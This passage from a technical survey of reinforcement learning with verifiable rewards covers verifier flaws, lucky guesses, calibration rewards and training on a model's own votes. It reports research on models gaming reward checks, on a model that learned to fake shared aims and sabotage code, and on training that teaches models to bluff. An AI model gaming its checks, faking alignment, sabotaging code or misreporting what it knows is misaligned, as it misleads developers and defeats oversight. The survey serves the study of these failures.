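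Such flaws are easy to find without access to the verifier's code. A simple search that tried responses from a fixed list of templates found one that fooled the mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiments show how vulnerable a verifier is but not how much damage training would do.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, the open-source checker used in several of the experiments on answer matching. It accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict a developer wants to be. A stricter checker rejected all ten but could read only 76% of the responses, while Math-Verify could read 90%.

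Fuzzing finds errors that a verifier could accept, but a particular policy may never make them. Before training, Zhang instead sampled 16 of the policy's own programs per task, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the extensive ones. The results predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on tasks that this audit flagged failed the extensive tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the test suites of just 18 tasks would have removed about half of these errors.

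The number of errors removed by a repair to a verifier can be a poor guide to the repair's value. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed a single wrong answer that the verifier had accepted on every question, and the other removed wrong answers that had each been accepted on only one question. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points with a larger step size. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the reward alone.

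### What preference pairs leave out

These experiments all used reinforcement learning, but their results suggest that training on preference pairs labelled by a fixed check can also reinforce wrong solutions that pass. Each pair contrasts a solution that the verifier accepted with one that it rejected, so no pair ranks a correct accepted solution above a wrong accepted one. If three of a policy's eight solutions pass and one of those three is wrong, random pairing makes the wrong solution the preferred response a third of the time. DPO then raises its probability relative to the rejected response, just as it would for a correct solution, and the likelihood term in Iterative RPO also favors it as much as a correct one.

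Zhang's groups in which every accepted program failed the extensive tests would be even worse, because the preferred program in any pair made from them would be one that failed. Sampling more pairs from the same eight responses wouldn't help. Such random errors are rare with short numerical answers, where rule-based checks accept almost no wrong answers, so the problem should be greatest for programs and other tasks with incomplete checks. A similar gap exists when unsound reasoning leads to a right answer, because the check would pass both that response and a soundly reasoned one, so the two can't form a pair.

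An audit could supply the missing comparisons. A developer who finds that one accepted solution is correct and another is wrong can pair them and use DPO to train the model directly on the distinction. None of these studies tried this, and the new pairs could lower the probability of correct solutions if the two solutions were very similar.

### Hacking that spreads beyond the graded task

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers of the most advanced language models have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on assessing specification gaming (meeting the literal terms of a task but not its purpose), cheating and overreach.

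A model that learns to cheat for reward can also start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to do things that the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code, including the study's own code. Safety training on chat-like prompts improved its behaviour in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

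The researchers told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without help. In one of their remedies, the training prompts described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't follow, which suggests that the wider effects depend partly on whether hacking is presented as acceptable. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment look like honest attempts rather than deliberate cheating, but didn't test whether rewarding them has wider effects.

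## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only final answers can grade all of them correctly and still reward bad reasoning. A model that reaches the right answer gets the full reward even if it made two errors that cancelled out, generalized from a few examples, or guessed.

### Lucky winners

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of its attempts at four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 60%. A quarter of the guesses are right, which adds 15% and brings the total of right answers to 55%. About 27% of the right answers are therefore lucky guesses, and they are labeled as preferred when preference pairs are built by checking answers against a key. The lucky share would be 13% with ten options and 43% with two.

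The share of lucky guesses can be much higher among the preferred solutions in training pairs than among all the correct solutions the model generates. Each pair needs a correct and a wrong solution to the same question. If the model always solves 40% of the questions and always guesses on the rest, the solved questions yield no wrong solutions and therefore no pairs. Every preferred solution in the training data then comes from a lucky guess.

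Faulty reasoning can also do better than a random guess, for example by ruling out options that are obviously wrong. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that a faulty solution reaches the right option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, $n$ is the number of options, and $s$ is the chance of success by other faulty routes. Adding options reduces only the second term. To study the first, they cut exam questions to two options, trained models on them with GRPO, and tested the models on questions with ten. When the wrong option was the one that Qwen2-7B chose least often, the trained model scored 39.9%. A randomly chosen wrong option gave 46.7%, and the most tempting one gave 47.0%. Removing obviously wrong options therefore helped much more than searching for the most deceptive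 ones.

### Why accuracy can rise anyway

Pang and colleagues noted that some of the winners in their ARC-Challenge pairs were probably right by luck, yet Iterative RPO still raised accuracy by about nine points. One reason is that guesses are more common among the losers than among the winners. In the example with 40% sound attempts, guesses make up all of the losers but only 27% of the winners, so on balance DPO trains the model to guess less.

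Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a similar result for GRPO. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances that sound and unsound reasoning reach the right answer. With large groups, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\;\text{ for sound reasoning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\;\text{ for unsound},$$

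where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, $p_c=0.4$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, which gives 0.90 and −0.60. A lucky guess gets the same 0.90 as a sound solution, but three guesses in four fail and get −1.11.

The theorem applies to unsound reasoning as a whole, not to every kind of it. A shortcut that always reaches the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound solution, so the reward does not discourage it. And if the model never reasons soundly on a question, training has no sound solution to favour.

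Pang and colleagues measured only answers, so the ARC result doesn't show whether the reasoning improved. Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning as well. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its untrained version at every $K$ up to 1,024. When only the answer counted, the untrained model caught up at moderately large $K$. They attribute this to right answers with faulty reasoning.

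### What reading the steps reveals

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and had people check the steps of solutions with right answers. When the model had been trained on its own right solutions, 12.4% of the checked solutions had at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% when a reward model trained on human step labels guided the training. The checkers often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both checkers had to find a mistake, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

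Replacing the answer check with a learned reward model reduced the figure from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though that model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Its scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, but it shows how a reward model can add something the answers alone don't provide.

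The gap is wider on harder problems. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound throughout. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems had sound reasoning. One unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, so many of the failures may be incomplete arguments rather than lucky guesses.

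Training may not fix this on the questions where the reasoning is worst. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind right answers. Scores were lower on questions that the model had rarely solved before training, and they stayed low throughout training on the hard questions that it failed to learn.

Written reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect determined before the model wrote the reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of them. On tasks where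 this dependence ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning first did about as well. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and allows another model to recover it improved both properties without lowering accuracy.

### A task in which the right reasons are known

Researchers usually need people or another model to judge reasoning, and either can be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this with a task for which a program can list the right reasons exactly. The model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent. Each case is described by ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which can be combined in 124,416 ways. For every case, the program finds every minimal set of features that settles the decision on its own.

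An explanation scores 1 if it cites every feature that matters and no others. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If three features settle a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its score is 0.55. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but it measures how well the explanation matches the rules' actual reasons, not whether the model used those reasons to reach its answer.

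A verifier that checked only the decision couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Given two explanations of different quality, it scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The team then trained a four-billion-parameter model with several rewards. Before this training, the model's faithfulness on new sets of rules was 0.731.

| Reward during training | Faithfulness after 150 steps | Steps with no training signal |
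|---|---|---|
| Exact reasons, two runs | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| Exact scoring of features that a language model identified | 0.865 | 26 |

The exact reward raised average faithfulness to 0.871. With the decision-only reward, nearly every response soon reached the right decision, so the responses in most groups agreed and training almost stopped.

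The reward for citing enough features did worse because it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite seven or eight features per case, which made almost any explanation sufficient. An incomplete check of the reasons can therefore be worse than no check.

These results come from a narrow setting, since few tasks have reasons that a program can list and the team trained no model above four billion parameters. It also tested several rewards in only one run each. In ten further runs with other software and models, the reward for citing enough features again did worse than the exact reward, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.2. Training on 14 real access policies was too easy to show a clear effect.

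### Finding better pairs in the model's own solutions

Developers can get more information from self-generated solutions without having people label the steps. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, build preference pairs at the first wrong step:

1. The model writes 100 solutions to each question, and an answer key marks them.
2. From each step of a wrong solution, the model writes four new completions. The first step from which none reaches the right answer counts as the first wrong step.
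3. The question and the steps before the error become the prompt. The rejected response is the wrong step alone, and the preferred response is a completion that reached the right answer from the same point.

DPO then leaves alone both the sound early steps and the steps after the error, which may follow logically from it. Compared with using ordinary pairs of whole solutions, this raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 74.8% to 78.5% on GSM8K and from 34.9% to 37.7% on MATH. Rejecting the later steps as well reduced GSM8K accuracy to 75.9%.

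The method improves the rejected solution in each pair but doesn't check the reasoning in the preferred one. Hwang and colleagues argue that a right numerical answer usually means sound reasoning, but acknowledge that this fails when there are few possible answers. If the model guesses after a wrong step on a four-option question, at least one of four completions reaches the right option 68% of the time, so the method's search for errors would usually miss that step.

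*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) uses follow-up questions to check a model's reasoning on multiple-choice problems. After the model writes its reasoning and chooses an option, it uses the same reasoning to answer a follow-up question on whether each option is correct. Reasoning that identifies the right option but gives no grounds for rejecting the others may fail some of these. The method fine-tunes the model on solutions that pass most follow-up questions, then applies DPO to a mixture of two kinds of pairs. One kind compares right and wrong answers. The other compares how many follow-up questions each solution passed, so it can rank one right answer above another.

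With Llama 3 8B, this method reached 69.5% on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, compared with 64.4% for fine-tuning on all solutions with right answers. On ARC-Challenge the gain was only 1.2 points. A model trained to give the ReClor answer with no reasoning scored 77.4%, so better reasoning wasn't the easiest way to raise accuracy. The follow-up questions test consistency rather than truth, so reasoning that merely asserts the right option could pass all of them.

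Rewarding steps doesn't guarantee better reasoning either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model's score on a measure of valid reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.40 after training with rewards for answers alone, and to 0.22 with rewards for steps alone. The step rewards led to longer solutions that often contradicted themselves.

### Proofs bring back the learned verifier

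A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, because the problem already states what to prove. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek therefore returned to a learned verifier. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound with minor gaps, and 0 if they were seriously flawed. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a language model to list a proof's problems and predict its score without a reference proof.

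A verifier trained only to match the scores could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws the proof doesn't have. DeepSeek therefore added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Including the meta-verifier's rating in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores just as accurately.

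The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also grades its own proof, and its reward, provided the format is right, is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A model that writes a flawed proof and accurately describes the flaws earns 0.24, whereas claiming that the proof is perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

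As the proofs improved, the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek used it to analyse each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. A proof received a low score only if several analyses supported that score, and full marks only if no reported flaw was confirmed. In the last two rounds, this process entirely replaced human labelling. With extensive search, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Human experts graded those proofs, so the results don't depend on the learned verifier's scores.

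Repeated checking helps less when the checkers share a weakness. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely adopted DeepSeek's reward but dropped its self-assessment part. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold medal threshold. Its own verifiers and a separate panel of models had both estimated about 32 points. The difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each.

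A formal proof checker could provide more independent labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a written proof as correct only if a version of it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. It then uses these labels to train a verifier for ordinary written proofs. Lean checks the mathematics exactly, but the labels still depend on a model's judgement that the two versions match.

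### Paying for guesses

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else also discourages honesty. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Preference pairs built from an answer key create the same incentive, because "I don't know" becomes the rejected response, sometimes paired with a lucky guess. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with a 0-or-1 reward eliminated admissions of ignorance.

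A common remedy is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering earns $q-\lambda(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only when

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with $\lambda=3$ when it is at least 75% likely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this describes an ideal policy whose confidence matches its true chance of being right.

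KARL found that models trained with a fixed reward of this kind often learned to abstain on every question. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO always gives abstaining a positive advantage. Early in training, this can teach the model to abstain on questions it could have learned to solve.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when a reward of this kind favours an unsupported claim over an honest attempt. In one of its tasks, a model classifies a program as buggy or correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of $r$ if a test confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives $b$ without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still receive $b$.

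An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $pr$ on average, so their basic prediction is that honesty survives training if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One of the programming models gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before training. The reward for a confirmed bug would therefore have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked claim.

They tested the prediction in seven settings, which covered logic puzzles, two programming models and abstention on grade-school mathematics. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. Runs well below 1 usually collapsed, but some just below it recovered because the model's honest attempts became more successful. At 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. When the reward for honest attempts was instead random, with the same initial average, every run below the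 threshold collapsed, so honesty recovered only when getting better at finding valid evidence increased the reward.

The threshold is less exact early in training. "Correct" is the right answer for programs without bugs, but learning to give it also makes the model more likely to bluff with the same answer on buggy ones. Models trained at ratios only slightly above 1 can therefore become less honest before they recover. Rewarding reported bugs too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs by the end of training, down from 80% and 74%.

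For abstention, the roles are reversed, because "I don't know" is the safe claim and an answer is the attempt. The largest safe penalty for a wrong answer is then $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model is right. For a model that is right 70.1% of the time, this is 2.3. A much larger penalty led the model to say "I don't know" even on problems it could solve.

The models had at most about four billion parameters, and the training used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it would move the threshold. In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether bluffing models could still tell the cases apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, still separated true from false claims well after honesty had collapsed. The training had changed the model's reports more than its ability to distinguish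 true claims from false ones.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward for this, called RLCR. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is now the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$ and the model's stated confidence is $q$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The reward also rises with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 100% gives −0.40.

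*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reward deliberately wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0 under either penalty. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer earns less than 0 on average unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. In one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on either penalty alone, without a reward for correctness, reduced accuracy from 9.3% to zero.

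A calibration reward also gives less credit for lucky guesses. On a four-option question, a lucky guess with a stated confidence of 25% earns 0.44, while a sound solution stated with certainty earns 1. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence expressed during the reasoning. But these rewards still depend on the answer key, and a model with a faulty method that reliably reaches the right answer can state full confidence and earn as much as one with a sound method.

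## Letting the model's own votes and judgements replace the reference answer

Some developers train without reference answers and use grades from the model being trained. They can then use any question, whether or not its answer is known, but the reward comes from the same network that training is changing.

### Grades, votes and confidence

A model can grade its own responses directly. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example of this on general instructions, used the model's grades to form preference pairs and trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

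Having a model grade its own solutions is most promising where checking a solution is easier than finding one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote the expressions and also judged whether they were right. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the policy began to exploit them, then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

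For questions with short final answers, a vote among the model's own sampled solutions can replace the reference answer, with the most common answer counted as correct. Self-consistency preference optimization (2024) uses such votes to form preference pairs. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses them as rewards while training on the test questions without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL result in which the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

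Confidence rewards need no final answer to compare. One version, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Other versions reward low entropy (little randomness in the choice of each token) or the probability of the whole response.

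### How a vote becomes a reward

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a question whose right answer is 12. Six solutions give 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. The majority answer is 12, so every solution gets the same reward as it would from an answer key. Under GRPO, the six right solutions each have an advantage of 0.82 and the four wrong ones each have −1.22.

Now suppose six solutions give 15 and only three give the correct answer, 12. The vote picks 15, and the correct solutions get the lowest advantage.

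| Answer | Solutions | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 6 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 12 (right) | 3 | −1.22 | 1.53 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

Preference pairs have the same problem. If a developer pairs a random solution that won this vote with a random one that lost, three in four pairs rank a wrong solution above a right one, and the rest compare two wrong ones.

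Sampling more solutions makes the vote a better measure of the model's most likely answer, which isn't necessarily the right one. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

He and colleagues show how repeated training strengthens the majority. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective raises it to

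$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, one full optimization raises the probability of the majority answer from 60% to 92%, and a second, starting from the new policy, raises it to 99%. A real update moves the probability only part of the way. The probability provably approaches 100% if each update raises it and the majority answer never changes. Once all ten solutions agree, the vote gives no further training signal, so a unanimous wrong answer goes uncorrected.

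They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Early gains and later collapse

The best-known large-scale test of voting is *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, an online algorithm that, like GRPO, compares solutions to the same question. Each step used 16 questions with 32 solutions each. One set of runs rewarded solutions that matched the current policy's majority vote, and the other rewarded those that matched the reference answer.

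The researchers trained on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and the 17,398 problems of the DAPO set, using each set separately. They measured average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on AMC, another American competition. At its peak, training on the model's own votes roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy with all three sets. With the MATH and AIME problems, it matched the best results from training on reference answers within statistical error. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance from reference answers.

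Without reference answers, accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving in training that used them. At 16 questions per step, the decline began about halfway through the first pass over the data. With MATH, the decline came after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because a vote measures only agreement. Agreement had been a useful sign of correctness early in training, before the policy learned to produce it without solving the problem.

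He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards, one based on votes and four on confidence. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. This is strong evidence that tuning alone doesn't prevent the decline, although most of the evidence comes from one small model.

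The rewards failed in different ways. Voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each token multiplies the reward by a number below one. Ten tokens with a probability of 95% each give a reward of 0.60, while a hundred tokens at 99% give 0.37. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is predictable and so lowers the average.

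The starting model also affected when training collapsed. With voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a version of Qwen already trained on worked reasoning remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with reference answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using a short training run with votes to choose a model for ordinary RLVR. They define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, which a developer can measure only with known answers, although they describe the test as needing no answer key.

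### Why more questions can make training less stable

When the reward comes from the model's own votes, training on more problems can cause collapse, even though more data usually makes overfitting less likely. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the policy exploited the reward with 512 or more. This helps explain why test-time training is safer, since a test may have only 30 or 40 questions. With so few questions, the policy soon gives each one a consistent answer, and the updates stop.

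Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect with a simplified model in which each of $N$ questions has two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to question $i$. On average, training changes it at the rate

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $F(z_i)$ is the average push from the vote towards whichever answer is currently more likely. The average of $F(z_i)$ over all questions is $\langle F\rangle$, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly shared parameters move all the answers together.

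The first term makes the model more confident on each question separately. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because training returns to each question less often. The second term moves the model towards the same answer on every question, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$. If half the questions favour one answer and half the other, their pushes cancel at first. Random sampling then creates a small imbalance, which grows while the model is undecided on most questions. With few questions, the model settles on separate answers before the imbalance is large enough to change them, but a larger $N$ gives the imbalance more time to grow.

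In one set of simulations, collapse became likely at about 536 questions. Doubling $\lambda$ reduced this threshold by a factor of four to five. Models that started out confident on every question never collapsed.

Ding also trained a small transformer to compare the sums of two groups of digits. Removing the direction in parameter space that moved all answers together prevented collapse in every run, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. Predicting the outcome from the untrained network was much harder, and the predictions were right in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the network from always giving the same one, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

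### Whether the early gains come from the votes

An early rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model learned from the votes. Shafayat's experiments all used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improves with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
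|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer among 64 samples from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had won the vote | 24.1 |
| Nothing in the response (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On this benchmark, rewarding answers by vote raised accuracy by less than six points more than rewarding them by coin toss. The rewards differed more clearly on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models. Reference answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Only reference answers significantly improved OLMo2 models on MATH-500. TTRL also often failed to improve models outside the Qwen family.

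Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. It already did this in 65% of them, making up the output because it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, and those without it at most 35%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Making the model begin by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without further training, but the same opening made Llama models worse.

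The habit of writing Python is only part of the explanation. When the team withheld rewards from solutions containing Python, rewarding the required format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much on MATH-500 as before. They suggest that some wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding solutions that match them still favours mostly sound reasoning.

Random rewards shouldn't favour any habit on average, because every solution has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy and the use of code to clipping. Clipping limits each token's relative increase, so a common token can gain more probability in one update than a rare one. Training can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, accuracy and code use didn't rise in the same way, though individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

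Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated limits on this effect and concluded that it is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy less random, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

Memorization is another possible cause. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on problems the models hadn't seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

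However, memorization can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Random rewards raised one version's accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, with most of the gain coming from four of eight runs. An earlier version gained only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from correct ones. Mao, Yu and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has nearly acquired.

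These gains are too erratic for random rewards to be a reliable method. Across 12 later versions of the model, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Picking out the successful runs also requires known answers.

Some reported improvements may come from a poor baseline rather than from training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers and official or standardized results. A convincing test of training on a model's own votes therefore needs a strong baseline, a comparison run with random rewards, and models and questions on which random rewards don't help.

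### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues give the best evidence that votes carry information. Using the same solutions, they compared the network update from votes with the one from reference answers. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two average updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on three Qwen and two Llama models. The update from a random reward had almost no overlap with the one from reference answers.

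Wrong votes do little harm in this account because each update combines many questions. With 64 or more questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's response to a question came from that question's own solutions. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch should still have made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

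If errors on different questions push the network in unrelated directions, their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The useful signal grows in proportion to the number of questions, because correct solutions to different problems have something in common. A batch with four times as many questions therefore has four times the signal but only twice the error.

Errors don't cancel if they share a pattern. When Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average update kept its direction, and its cosine with the update from the correct rewards was about 1. When they chose the same share by solution length instead, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right answers. This agrees with the experiments on verifier errors, in which systematic mistakes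 did more harm than random ones.

The comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because grading against reference answers produces no update on them. When all 16 are wrong, voting can still reward the most common wrong answer, so the comparison misses part of the error from voting.

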